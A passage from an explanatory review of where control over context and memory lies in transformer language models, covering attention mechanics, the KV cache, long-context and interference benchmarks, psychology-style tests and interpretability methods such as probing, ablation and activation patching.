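# Where control over context and memory lies in transformer language models

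## What are context and memory in a transformer, and what would it mean to control them?

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. It produces whole answers by repeating this step and adding each new piece to the text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and large language models still build on it. The context window is the text the model can read while it computes the next piece. Instructions, documents and the earlier part of a conversation all reach the model through this window. To answer a question about a contract, for instance, the model has to find the relevant clause among thousands of words and use it correctly.

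A transformer has no component like a desktop computer's processor, which issues explicit instructions to read from memory and write to it. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024) notes that the standard design has no specialised architecture for working memory. Transformers still succeed at tasks that seem to require it, so whatever directs the reading and writing must have formed during training. It could be one mechanism or many that share the work.

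### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. For each token, the model first looks up a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. "Bank" starts with the same vector in "the river bank" and "money at the bank", but by the end of processing the two vectors differ greatly because the model's layers have mixed in information from the surrounding words.

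Each layer has an attention part, which consists of several attention heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Large models stack many layers; GPT-3 has 96. Both parts work by addition. If x is the vector at some position when it enters a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, as Zheng, Wang and colleagues do in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), the layer computes

x′ = x + (the sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)

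x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and passes x″ on to the next layer. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and from these scores come the probabilities.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It is a channel between layers that does no processing of its own, and any later layer can read what an earlier one added. That information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so the stream is a kind of memory, but its space is limited. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space by writing the negative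 of what they read. If that is right, part of the management of this memory already lies with scattered components that nobody would identify as a controller.

The MLP processes each position separately. In the original design, it expands a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) notes that attention is the only operation that makes one token's vector depend on another's. Information from an earlier sentence can therefore reach the current word only through an attention head. MLPs still matter for control because they write into the same stream that later heads take as input, so they can affect where those heads read.

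### How an attention head reads

An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors. The query represents what the current position needs, the key represents what a position offers for matching, and the value is the content that the head copies if the match is good. At the current position t, the head compares its query q with the key k of every position up to and including its own:

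sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₜ))

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₜvₜ

Here s is a score, w a weight, v a value and d the number of entries in a key. The function in the middle line, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one, is the softmax. With the queries, keys and values of all positions as the rows of three matrices, Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

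Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If two vectors each have 64 independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a standard deviation of 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push the softmax into a region where training makes little progress.

A small example shows where the flexibility comes from. Suppose a head can read three earlier tokens, "cat", "dog" and a full stop, whose keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The current token's query, already divided by √d, is (4, 1). The scores are then 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (they don't add up to exactly one because of rounding). The head's output is almost entirely the value of "cat".

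If the query changes to (1, 4) while every stored key and value stays the same, the scores become 1, 4 and 0, the weights become 0.05, 0.94 and 0.02, and the head reads "dog". What the head reads depends on a query that the model computes at the moment of reading, from the residual stream at the current position. A good part of the problem of control is therefore finding out where the information in that stream that shapes the query came from.

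A head's query and key matrices determine which positions it attends to, meaning which positions receive large weights. Its value matrix, together with an output matrix that writes the result back into the residual stream, determines what it copies from those positions. Elhage and colleagues show that the two are completely separable in the algebra. Two heads could both attend to "dog", and one might copy the identity of the animal while the other copied only the fact that the word is a noun. A plot of a head's attention weights therefore shows where the head reads but not what it copies. Elhage and colleagues derived this on models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The algebra applies to any standard transformer, but their findings about what heads learn to do need to be checked separately in larger models.

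Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none of them receives another's output. One head can therefore control another at the same position only from an earlier layer, through the residual stream.

### What the model keeps, and for how long

The model processes all the tokens in a prompt in parallel and stores each layer's keys and values for them in the KV cache. It then generates one token at a time. For each new token, the model computes a query, key and value at every layer, compares the query with all of that layer's stored keys, and adds the new key and value to the cache. Later tokens can access earlier ones only through this cache.

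The cache works because the model masks later tokens, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. As a result, the vectors at a position never depend on later text, which Pustovit (2026) proves layer by layer in *Knowledge Packs*. A token's starting vector depends only on that token and its position. If the vectors entering a layer at the first hundred positions do not depend on later text, then neither do their queries, keys and values. The heads at those positions read only from those positions, and the MLP processes each position separately, so the vectors leaving the layer do not depend on later text either. The same argument applies at every layer. Pustovit also tested the result by caching reference paragraphs on their own and attaching a question afterwards. Over 700 questions, on two models of 8 billion parameters, the outputs were identical to those with the paragraphs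 in the prompt.

So no later token can change a past position's entries. If a user pastes in a contract and then asks about the notice period, the entries for the contract contain no information about the question. If the text says that Ben has a dog and later corrects this to a cat, the original entries stay the same, and the model must add new entries for the correction and read those instead. In a transformer that attends in both directions, as *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) explains, each new token would alter the keys and values at every position, making exact caching of this kind impossible. Software outside the model, however, can edit cached values, as Pustovit did, or delete entries to save memory, the subject of *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026).

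*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that a longer context window does not amount to working memory, because the cache only grows and lacks the logic to update some contents and protect others. This describes storage accurately, but a system that never overwrites anything can still read very selectively, as the example with the two queries shows. The argument does not rule out that the model does its selecting when it reads from the cache.

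The model's weights are a third kind of memory, besides the residual stream and the cache. Training sets them, and they don't change during a conversation. Researchers call what a model has learned in training its parametric knowledge, to distinguish it from information in the context. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses prompts in which the two conflict. If a prompt states that Paris is the capital of Italy, a model that then completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France" draws on parametric knowledge, while one that completes it with "Italy" draws on the context. In the literature, "memory" can refer to the weights, the cache or the residual stream. The weights outlast every conversation, the cache lasts as long as the text it encodes (unless software intervenes), and the residual stream at a position matters only while the model computes that position.

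### Four jobs

A model given the prompt "Anna has a cat. Ben has a dog. The French word for Ben's pet is" has to do four things to produce the correct continuation, "chien".

- Selecting: at the last word, the model has to settle which earlier information matters. Here that is Ben's pet, even though Anna's pet is the same kind of thing.
- Storing: while reading the second sentence, the model has to leave something in the cache that marks the dog as Ben's, in a form that later positions can match.
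- Retrieving: one or more heads have to bring the content "dog" from its position to the last one.
- Using: the model has to turn "dog" into "chien", which also takes parametric knowledge of French.

The model stores information first and selects from it later, when it processes the question. If it outputs "dog", it has retrieved the right item but failed to use it as the prompt required. If it outputs "chat", it may have selected the wrong owner's pet, or it may have failed to link each animal to its owner properly when storing them. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell which, because either failure can produce the same output.

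Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, did this for the N-back task, which psychologists use on people. The subject sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Language models get worse at this as N grows, much as people do, although the whole series remains in their context. Gong examined 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters and asked where the most important attention heads attended when a model missed a true match. The heads attended somewhere else on only 7 to 16 per cent of these misses, depending on N. On 41 to 57 per cent, they attended to the right letter but their outputs already pointed to the wrong answer. On the other 27 to 43 per cent, their outputs pointed to the right answer but later layers lost it.

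By contrast, when a model wrongly reports a match because the current letter appeared at a neighbouring position, the heads have nearly always attended to that neighbour. Gong explains that these heads search for the same letter wherever it occurred, and that the model should then have detected that the distance was wrong. The model's internal activations contained the information needed to do this. A simple classifier that Gong trained on them told true matches from these near misses almost perfectly at N = 2, while the model's own answers did so barely better than chance. This is good evidence that, at least in this task and in models that are small compared with today's leading systems, finding an item and using it correctly are separate processes, so explaining where a head attends would account for only part of the behaviour.

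### What a single controller could be

The idea of looking for a controller comes from psychology. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch found that filling people's short-term memory with irrelevant material impaired their reasoning, comprehension and learning only moderately. They inferred that working memory must include more than a short-term store, and proposed a "central executive" of limited capacity that controls attention. As Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) recount in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, critics objected that this was little more than a name for a homunculus, a little person in the head who does what the theory should explain. Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014), in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, add that splitting the executive into functions such as "inhibition" and "updating" often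 just replaces one homunculus with several. Some psychologists would drop the executive in favour of distributed processes without central control, but Hitch and colleagues consider this premature because nobody has shown how such processes would do everything attributed to the executive. We can likewise ask whether transformers have a central controller or distributed control, but labelling a part "the controller" would not explain how control works. The psychological dispute is not evidence about transformers, which have different parts and may produce similar errors for different reasons.

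The claim that a transformer has a single controller could mean at least three things, and evidence for one need not support the others.

In the most literal sense, control over context and memory would lie in a small set of components, perhaps a dozen heads or a group of neurons, whose outputs determine what many other components read. Without them, the model would still hold the text in its cache but would no longer retrieve the right parts of it.

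A controller could also be a direction in the model's activations, meaning a fixed vector. The model might follow the context when more of this vector is present and rely on what it learned in training when less is. It would be a single control even if many components wrote it and many responded to it. Pustovit tested a vector for changing coding style rather than the use of context. Pustovit computed the difference between the cached values for careful and sloppy code examples, then added it to the cached values before the model wrote code. On one model, this raised the score for defensive programming from 0.60 to 1.93 on a scale from 0 to 9, while guidance given as text in the prompt scored 3.67. Adding the vector was therefore enough to shift the behaviour, but this doesn't establish whether the model relies on it when nobody intervenes.

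Finally, the model might have a shared format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that this would be useful because the model could write an intermediate result once and many different processes could then read it. This is the weakest of the three readings, because even convincing evidence that many components read from one format would not show what determines which information gets into it.

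A candidate of any of these kinds has to pass four tests, and Gong's experiments happen to illustrate most of them.

A candidate is necessary if removing it hurts the model's performance on the job more than removing randomly chosen parts of the same size. Gong ablated the ten most important heads by replacing their outputs with their averages, and measured the loss in d′, a score of how well the model tells matches from non-matches (zero is chance). The score fell in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, by a median of 0.93, while ablating ten random heads from the same layers had no effect. But in the largest model the median loss was only 0.21, which suggests that bigger models spread this work over more heads.

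If a candidate is sufficient, putting its state from one situation into another should change the output to match. Gong ran each model on two series that differed only in the letter to be compared, so that the correct answer flipped, and copied the output of a single head from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. At N = 2, the best head recovered between 16 and 73 per cent of the difference, depending on the model.

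A controller should do the same job across different tasks, wordings and kinds of content, and this generality is what most distinguishes it from a specialised part. Gong's heads have not been tested for it, because all these results come from one task. In earlier work, researchers labelled some heads as promoting the context and others as promoting parametric knowledge, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues later found that these heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict between the two sources changes slightly. A head whose role depends on such details may take part in the decision, but it can hardly control the decision in general.

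Intervening on a true controller should change what the model selects, stores, retrieves or uses and leave its other abilities largely alone. Without this requirement of specificity, a component could pass the other tests just by being necessary for most of what the model does. Deleting the whole first layer, for example, would probably ruin every task that uses context, but it would also ruin grammar and spelling, so it wouldn't show that the first layer directs the use of memory. The intervention also needs a control for comparison. When Gong weakened the signals that identify the irrelevant letters, the median score rose by 0.60, while removing a random set of directions of the same size changed it by −0.03, so the gain came from those signals.

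The tests differ by kind of candidate. Testing whether a direction is necessary means removing it from the activations, and testing whether it is sufficient means adding it. Testing a shared format means writing one piece of content into it and checking whether many unrelated operations use that content. Any candidate may pass the tests for one of the four jobs and fail them for the rest. For example, a head that copies "dog" to the end of the prompt could be necessary and sufficient for retrieving the word, yet have no influence on whether the model was looking for Ben's pet or Anna's.

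## How well do models use what is in their context?

Researchers can measure how well a model uses its context without examining the model's internals. They write a prompt whose correct answer they know, change one feature of the prompt, such as its length or the number of misleading items, and count how often the model still answers correctly. A careful design can test one of the four jobs separately, for instance by making a fact so easy to find that the model can only fail at using it. The count alone can't identify which components are responsible for the result, although several of the studies below draw conclusions about them.

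### Finding one sentence in a long text

Gregory Kamradt published the needle-in-a-haystack test in 2023. The tester inserts one sentence (the needle) into a long text about other things and asks the model about it. For example, the tester might hide "The code for the archive door is 7318" in a collection of essays and ask for the code. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models were least accurate when the information they needed was near the middle of the context and most accurate when it was near the beginning or the end.

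A perfect needle score is weak evidence of how well a model handles harder uses of context. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on whole books, gives three reasons: the needle is only about one sentence of evidence, it stands out because it is unrelated to the surrounding text, and the task is too artificial to predict performance on real ones. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, add that the search is local, since a model that has found the needle can ignore everything else. The question also usually repeats the needle's words. A query built from "archive door" then matches keys built from the same words, with nothing else in the text competing for attention, so a few heads that copy matching passages could be enough to answer the question.

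NoLiMa, a 2025 test whose name is short for "no literal matching", removes the words that the question and the needle share. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to link the opera house to the city using parametric knowledge. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that as the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, NoLiMa accuracy fell from 36.7 to 17.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.6 to 4.0 per cent for Qwen3-4B, both small open models. On an ordinary question-answering task, their accuracy fell only from 86.4 to 77.0 per cent and from 85.2 to 75.4 per cent, respectively. Both models already failed most NoLiMa questions at 4,000 tokens, so much of the difficulty lies in making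 the link, and length makes it worse. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the test to texts of up to a million characters and also requires the model to cite the needle, which helps to distinguish an answer based on the text from a lucky guess.

RULER, from 2024, covers a wider range of tasks, with eight kinds of needle task, two question-answering tasks, two that ask for the most common words in a text, and one in which the model follows a chain of assignments such as x1 = 100, x2 = x1. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) used RULER to compare 3-billion-parameter models they had trained, which differed only in whether they divided the same attention budget among many narrow heads or a few wide ones. Averaged over lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, the narrow-headed model scored 48.3 out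 of 100 and the wide-headed one 58.5. On short tasks that needed no retrieval, they scored almost the same, 49.7 and 50.5. Long-context retrieval ability can therefore vary while general ability hardly changes, although every version still got worse at the longest lengths.

Multi-round tests add distractors that closely resemble the target. Google researchers introduced one such test, multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), in 2024, and OpenAI turned it into a public benchmark in 2025. The context is a long conversation in which a user asks for many essays and poems. The model must then reproduce one particular reply, such as the second of several poems on the same subject. Since all of those poems match the subject, the model must also keep track of their order. OpenAI's GraphWalks is even further from simple lookup. Its context lists the connections of a large network, and the model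 must trace paths through it.

Jain and Velingker ran some of the newest such tests on commercial models. Their prompt is a list of about 26,000 random strings, or roughly 128,000 tokens, and the model must find the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. A harder version adds eight decoys, each a run of five strings in order except for one swapped pair. They also built both versions from real documents, some of them longer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models that could write out their reasoning first, with reasoning set to high.

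| Text and decoys | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, no decoys | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Random strings, decoys scattered | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Random strings, decoys near the target | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Real documents, no decoys | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Real documents, decoys scattered | 49 | 36 | 11 |
| Real documents, decoys near the target | 93 | 68 | 56 |

The models could tell the target from the decoys when all of them lay close together. Jain and Velingker suspect that the models find the cluster quickly because it forms a distinctive region, which would explain why decoys near the target even helped. The models failed at searching the whole text. But scattered decoys hurt performance much less in real documents, and most failures came from models reaching the limit of 16,000 output tokens before they answered. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4 solved 92 per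 cent of the random lists without decoys. Its score then fell to 10 per cent when the strings were shortened to fit 60,000 items into the same number of tokens. These scores measure how efficiently a model searches as well as how well it reads.

### Length without distraction

A model can fail on a long prompt because it doesn't find the relevant passage, or because it finds the passage and then reasons badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took problems that models solve well when short, split each into evidence and a question, and inserted irrelevant text between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only exact copies. With 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly,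 as well as it did on the short versions, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2 per cent lower.

Du and colleagues then used progressively less distracting filler. In one example, the evidence is "Let x1=100, and x2=x1. If x3=x2+46, then what is x3?" The model answers 146 when the question follows immediately. With 25,000 spaces in between, its output restates that x2 equals 100 but then says the value of x2 is missing. Even when they moved the evidence next to the question and put the spaces before both, Llama's performance fell by up to 20 per cent and Mistral-7B's by up to 17 per cent.

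In the strictest version, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that no head could attend to it. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the evidence and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score for adding three variables out of a list of fifty fell from 97 to 47 per cent, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 86.1 to 66.5 per cent. Distraction can't explain these losses, which Du and colleagues connect to earlier findings that training leaves models biased towards certain positions.

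The phrase "perfect retrieval" slightly overstates the result, however. The model recited the evidence in a different run, which shows that it can copy the evidence on request, but not that it reads the right parts while solving the problem. A model that can recite all fifty variables might still attend to the wrong three when it adds. The experiment separates finding the passage from solving the problem, but it doesn't separate choosing the right parts of the passage from using them.

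The effect does not seem to be inherent to transformers either. With spaces as filler, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors on the variable sums at any length, and Gemini did better on the mathematics problems than it had without filler. A simple remedy also helped the weaker models. Mistral could already retrieve most of the evidence it needed from the long prompt. When Du and colleagues had it first recite that evidence and then solve the problem in a fresh, short prompt, its score on mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler rose from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent.

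### Many values for one variable

In the next group of tests, the relevant item is easy to locate but surrounded by outdated versions of itself. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, borrowed the idea from research on proactive interference, in which earlier material disrupts people's memory for later material. The model reads a stream such as "visual art: Braque; tools: hook remover; visual art: Pollock", which might end with "visual art: seascape" and "tools: hammer", and must then give the latest value of each key. Wang and Sun used 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each, in random order, and tested models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters.

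Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of values, so going from 10 to 20 values lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. The largest models declined more slowly. At low loads, models that erred typically gave a value from slightly before the latest one. At moderate loads, the wrong answers came from much further back, and at high loads the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the stream. People do well on this kind of task, and their accuracy levels off as outdated values accumulate.

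Wang and Sun also kept the stream the same and varied how many keys they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect with two keys and below 5 per cent with 46. This rules out prompt length as the cause of the drop, though answering for 46 keys also takes a much longer output. In another experiment, they joined several words into one value, as in "AppleOrangeBanana". Accuracy fell below 40 per cent for every model at ten words and below 5 per cent at forty. They concluded that longer values, extra keys and extra updates all use up one limited resource. Ordinary copying errors could also explain the drop with longer values, without a shared resource. If an answer counts only when the whole string is right, a model that copies each word correctly 91 per cent of the time will get ten words right in 39 per cent of cases and forty words in 2 per cent.

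Telling models to forget earlier information helped little. Wang and Sun inserted sentences telling the model to forget all earlier values of a key, or to concentrate on what followed. At 100 updates, the instruction to forget improved performance by less than ten percentage points, and errors clustered around the instruction. Models could correctly state that the answer was at the end, but this didn't help them retrieve it. In three of four comparisons, the version of a model trained to reason step by step did no better than the ordinary version. Wang and Sun took these results as evidence that transformers lack a "true top-down control system" and can't decide what to use or forget.

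One of their own results counts against this. They inserted a fake exchange into the stream, in which the user asked for the current values, the assistant answered and the user began a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it otherwise did with 30 to 45. The models could evidently discount earlier text when the boundary looked like the end of a finished exchange, a pattern familiar from conversational training. A plain request to forget didn't have the same effect. That seriously limits what users can control, but it doesn't show that models ignore every cue.

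In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) showed 39 models identical streams of values and asked for either the first or the latest value in a category. With three values per category, accuracy averaged about 94 per cent on both questions. With 300, it fell to about 25 per cent for the first value and 3 per cent for the latest. Every model did better on the first value, whereas in people new material usually disrupts old memories more than old memories disrupt new ones. Parameter count accounted for 49 per cent of the variation between models on the first value but only 6 per cent on the latest, and scores on the two questions hardly correlated. This is evidence against a single memory capacity that serves both.

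They attribute the models' poor scores for recent values to the architecture of attention, but the spread between models makes that doubtful. On a scale that runs to about 188, the reasoning model o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. Averages also hide how the models failed, because with 200 or more values, session scores swung between above 85 per cent and below 5 per cent. If a capacity ran out gradually, one would expect more scores in between.

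*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results in this line. In its simplest test, one variable changes repeatedly among unrelated lines. Large open models and GPT-4o still made errors with 64 outdated values, but answered every prompt of the same length correctly when the variable had never changed. This comparison controls for length more cleanly than Wang and Sun's. With 256 outdated values, GPT-4o gave an old one on 32 of 36 prompts even when it reasoned briefly first, while the better reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini, got all 36 right.

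Models still make mistakes on more complicated histories. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that move items among 16 slots and asked which item a given slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine more of its responses were cut off at the output limit. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots. Reconstructing such a history takes a long chain of calculation, and one mistake about an early swap makes every result that depends on it unreliable. Failing this test is therefore weaker evidence of trouble selecting the latest value than failing the simple test.

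### Tests borrowed from psychology

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, EACL 2026) gave models a battery of tests that psychologists use on people. The main group was six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the researchers varied the wording of the instructions in thirty ways.

The models did well on memory tests. In operation span, a person or model checks sums such as (5 × 2) + 1 = 8 while remembering a number after each one. The models scored 92 to 99 per cent, against roughly 53 per cent for people. They also repeated 50 digits almost perfectly, where people manage about seven. But a person has to remember the digits after they disappear, while a model can reread them at every step, so this forward span test mostly measures copying. The models' lead shrank when the task required more than copying. When they had to repeat 15 digits in reverse order,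 scores ranged from zero for Qwen2-7B to 83 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B.

The models did worse on control of attention. In the flanker task, the model sees a row such as C C C B C C C and must respond only to the middle letter. When the surrounding letters called for the opposite response, the models were right 40 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 93 to 96 per cent for people. Reasoning nearly removed the deficit. Llama-3.1-8B scored 47 per cent on these conflicting rows and a version trained to reason scored 91, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 64 to over 98. The models generated several hundred tokens or more of reasoning for a task that takes a person about half a second.

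The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures flexibility. The subject sorts cards by number, colour or shape without being told which rule applies, learns only whether each choice was right, and must notice when the rule changes. Healthy adults get about 77 per cent right. Given the same instructions as people, most models scored around 31 per cent, close to the score from picking one of the three rules at random for each card. Explicit advice on strategy raised the best score to 52 per cent. Reasoning helped one Qwen model somewhat but did not help a Llama model, and many chains of reasoning did not finish within 30,000 tokens.

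The models scored poorly mostly because they failed to learn the rule in the first place, as de Langis and colleagues recognise. "Inflexible" may therefore be the wrong word, since an inflexible subject learns a rule and sticks to it after it has changed. Such errors made up at most 10 per cent of the models' responses, against 12 per cent for people, and nearly all the models' other mistakes fitted neither the old rule nor the new one. De Langis and colleagues also say that such behaviour doesn't reveal a model's internal computations.

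Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) conclude in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* that artificial attention lacks executive control. They base this on the Stroop task, in which a person sees colour words in mismatched ink, such as "red" printed in blue, and has to name the ink colour while suppressing the urge to read the word. They found that leading models failed as the list of words grew. But a longer list also makes it harder for a model to keep its place, so to attribute the failures to the conflict between word and colour, one would have to show that models still do well on equally long lists without that conflict.

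In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on the N-back task, which requires judging whether each letter in a series matches the one N places back. Their main model had one layer with one attention head and no MLP. Each series had 24 letters, 8 of them matches. During training, attention gathered on the position N places back. Accuracy declined with the logarithm of N up to N = 6, and attention spread more widely as N grew. Gong and Zhang suggest that this spreading limits the models' working memory capacity.

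Their evidence for the cause is a correlation, and the model's stripped-down design could also produce errors in another way. Even with attention fixed on the right letter, the model could only add a contribution from the earlier letter to one from the current letter. No such sum can test whether two letters are the same. If "A, A" and "B, B" both score above the threshold for a match, then "A, B" and "B, A" can't both score below it, because the two pairs of scores have the same total. To detect matches, the head has to vary its attention according to the letters. Most of the models with a second layer or more heads exceeded 95 per cent on the versions up to N = 3, with only slight declines, so the severe limit applies to a single head working alone. In the much larger pretrained models that Gong studied later, attention to the wrong letter explained only a minority of missed matches.

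### From failure to mechanism

Failures like these do not show that transformers have no executive control, and the human tests were never meant to support that inference. People also slow down when the flankers conflict with the target, and psychologists explain the delay by the effort of suppressing the flankers. Interference would arise from a controller of limited strength, but also from a competent controller that received the wrong information, or from many components that jointly determined the response without any controller.

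Successes are more informative about the architecture than failures. If some transformers return the latest of 257 values every time, the architecture doesn't make the task impossible. A single pass through the layers may still lack the necessary control, and reasoning models may make up for this by writing intermediate steps into their own context. The flanker results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because the reasoning models also differed in training.

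The failures could still have ordinary explanations, such as tokenisation and training data. De Langis and colleagues checked that no two letters in their flanker rows shared a token, which rules out the simplest version of the tokenisation explanation. But a model still has to work out which letter is in the middle from a sequence of tokens, whereas a person can see it at a glance. Reversing digits poses a similar problem. As for training data, models have read many finished exchanges between a user and an assistant, but probably very few card-sorting sessions in which the only feedback is "right" or "wrong". De Langis and colleagues expect that training on such tasks could help.

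Position is the best supported of these explanations. Besides the masking experiment, Guo and colleagues moved a sentence that mentioned an old preference, explicitly labelled as outdated, closer to the question without changing any of the messages. Qwen2.5-7B then returned the old preference in 36.7 per cent of cases, up from 14.8, while GPT-4o never did so in either arrangement. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* reports that changing how the model encodes position according to the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2 to 29.1 per cent. Because these failures vary with position and how it is encoded, they are weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to use its context.

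Deciding between the explanations requires examining the model's activations. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the final-layer activations at the point where the model answers. When Qwen2.5-7B wrongly gave an old value, the classifier still assigned the current one a probability of 84.8 per cent on average, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when they trained it on shuffled labels. The information was therefore present at the point of answering, which argues against the model having lost the update, though a classifier can read information that the model doesn't use.

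Their explanation is that outdated values compete for attention. In a simplified model, a head copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. If the current value's score exceeds that of each of k old values by a margin m, the softmax gives it the weight

w = eᵐ / (eᵐ + k)

With a margin of 3, w is 0.83 for 4 old values, 0.24 for 64 and 0.07 for 256. To keep w at one half, the margin would have to grow as the logarithm of k, the number of old values. The current value can therefore be the best match and still receive less weight than the old ones combined, with no change in any controller. This can't be the full explanation for models that always output the most probable token, because no single old value outweighs the current one here. Guo and colleagues found that the margin itself deteriorates in five real models, where conflicting updates shifted the match between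 query and keys towards old values.

Interventions supported this. One experiment used 120 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had answered incorrectly. Renaming only the earlier variables, so that nothing competed with the current value, led the model to answer correctly. Copying the keys of the old values from the successful run into the failed one closed 49 per cent of the gap between the two runs in how strongly the model preferred the current value to the old one. Copying the current value's keys made matters worse. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, removing the heads that most promoted old values corrected 38.4 per cent of errors on new examples, against 8.7 per cent for random heads from the same layers. So at least in these models, the error arises largely from how the model selects what to read at the answer position.

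Another experiment on Pythia shows how late that selection happens. Guo and colleagues replaced the key of the latest update with one from a successful run. When the question came immediately after the update, this corrected 92.8 per cent of the errors. When the rest of the conversation came first, including another mention of the old value, the same replacement corrected only 8.7 per cent. The later text could not alter the replaced key in the cache, but it could add new entries that competed with it.

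## How can one tell whether a component controls retrieval or only takes part in it?

Guo and colleagues traced errors to selection by changing keys inside the model and checking whether the answer changed. The five main methods for finding out what a component does are, from weakest to strongest, reading attention weights, probing, ablation, activation patching and path patching. None of them alone shows whether a component controls retrieval, because the answer depends on the head that copies "dog" as much as on whatever made that head look for Ben's pet.

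### Attention weights and probes

Attention weights are the easiest evidence to collect. They show where a head reads, and a weight near zero means that the head did not copy much from that position. But in Gong's N-back experiments, heads often attended to the right letter even when the model answered wrongly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recounts how early work that visualised attention soon led to a debate about whether attention could explain what happens inside a model. Attention plots also don't identify what controls retrieval, because the weights result from a comparison of queries and keys, and a plot shows the resulting selection without showing what caused it.

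A probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations, like the ones that Gong and Guo and colleagues used. If it works on new prompts, the information is present at the position and layer it was trained on, but the model may not use it. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a simple probe can miss information that is there, while a complex one can learn accidental patterns.

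Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gives an example of information that is easy to read from a model's activations but that the model apparently does not use. Qwen2.5-7B solved problems of the form (a ± b) × c, and its activations clearly showed whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. Quirke computed the direction that separated the two and added it to the residual stream while the model answered. If the model relied on this direction to choose the operation, some answers should have switched. None did in 32 trials each way, which puts the true switching rate below 11 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because one of the two injections hardly affected the output and the experiment tested only one layer.

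### Ablation and self-repair

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary. Researchers can replace its output with zeros, with its average output (as Gong did), or with its output on an unrelated prompt. A large drop in performance shows that the component is necessary, but not that it controls retrieval. A small drop doesn't prove that the component is unnecessary, because other components may make up for its absence.

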